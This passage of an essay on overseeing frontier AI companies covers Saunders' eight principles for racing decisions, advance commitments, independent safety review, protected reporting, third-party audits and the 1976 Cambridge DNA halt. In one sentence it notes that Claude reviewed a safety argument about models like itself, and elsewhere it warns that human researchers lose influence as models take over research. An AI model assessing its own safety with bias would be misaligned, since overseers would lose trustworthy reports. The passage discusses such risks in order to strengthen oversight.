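Anonymous sources cannot show how common these doubts are, and worried people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. But the reports fit a narrower version of the distortion view, in which leaders are the last to notice the company's failings because they have the most at stake in its reputation.

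Staff are also an unreliable check because they can side with a company's leaders as well as against them. In 2023 OpenAI's employees helped bring Altman back after the board fired him by threatening to quit. Such threats work only while companies need their staff, and AI is already taking over part of their work. If a company's models come to do most of its research, its human researchers will lose much of their influence just as the models become most dangerous.

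### Rules that do not depend on trusting oneself

Saunders looked for rules that would help even someone who was biased, misinformed or under the influence of colleagues. The result was eight principles:

- Seek the broadest legitimate authority you can for risky decisions.
- Do not impose large risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
- If you are in a race, decide in advance when you would leave it.
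- Keep checking how close the race really is.
- Compare the harm of a rival's winning with the risks of racing.
- Seriously try the alternatives.
- Do not give power to people whom nobody can hold accountable.
- Notice when you can no longer keep to your principles.

The second can be expressed as a number. In the earlier example of biased assessors, the three 10 per cent errors would together inflate the ratio of benefit to harm by a factor of 1.1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9), or about 1.36. The project would therefore be worth doing only if these assessors estimated its benefits to be at least 1.36 times its harms. Saunders thinks a ratio of 1.1 is not enough but 10 might be. A tenfold margin would allow for much larger errors, but it would also block many good projects.

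No study has tested these principles together. Saunders argues for them from experience at OpenAI and from the history of the Manhattan Project, which many physicists joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Joseph Rotblat left once it was clear that Germany would not, but almost all the others stayed, which shows how easily people can find new reasons to continue a race after their original reason is gone.

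**Commitments fixed in advance.** Biologists largely kept to the 1974 moratorium until Asilomar, and the flu researchers kept to theirs in 2012, so voluntary pauses can hold for about a year. Anthropic has also met public goals with deadlines. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic assessed its own work, and the goal did not require it to hold back a product. Its promise to pause, which it abandoned, is more relevant. A developer could make such promises harder to abandon by delaying any loosening for six months and requiring its trustees' public consent.

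Saunders doubts that people who have worked hard to make something safe can think critically about how it might fail, and would have independent people review the safety argument. A company could also appoint someone to argue against every release. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought more originally when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. That is a reason to give the job to real sceptics, such as employees who already doubt the models. Anthropic included a review by Claude in its August risk report. Claude may spot errors, but Anthropic trained it, and it was assessing an argument about whether models like itself are safe.

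**Protected reporting.** Departing OpenAI employees once had to sign agreements under which they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. Saunders points out that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting safety adviser and then used such an agreement to silence them. OpenAI withdrew the terms after they became public. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and Anthropic (2026) has a policy against retaliation for reporting breaches of its safety rules. The best evidence that reporting helps expose wrongdoing comes from workplace fraud. Of the cases that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed for its 2024 report, 43 per cent were detected through tips, far more than through any other method. That figure leaves out undetected fraud, and an employee can report only a danger that somebody has noticed.

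*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. On a scale from −2 to 2, third-party audits of models scored 1.8, while telling a government before releasing a model scored 0.9. Respondents from AI companies supported the 50 proposed practices slightly more strongly than academics did. The survey measured support for outside checks but did not test whether they work. Anthropic's own policy goes further, recommending that third parties decide whether each company's safety arguments are adequate.

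Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a real veto on a small scale in 1976. Its city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of local residents, most of them not scientists, studied whether the work should go ahead. Many researchers expected the board to decide out of ignorance. After months of hearings, the residents recommended allowing the experiments with a few extra precautions, and the council agreed in early 1977. The halt lasted about seven months, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. A seven-month delay would cost a frontier AI company far more than it cost Harvard, unless its rivals had to wait too.
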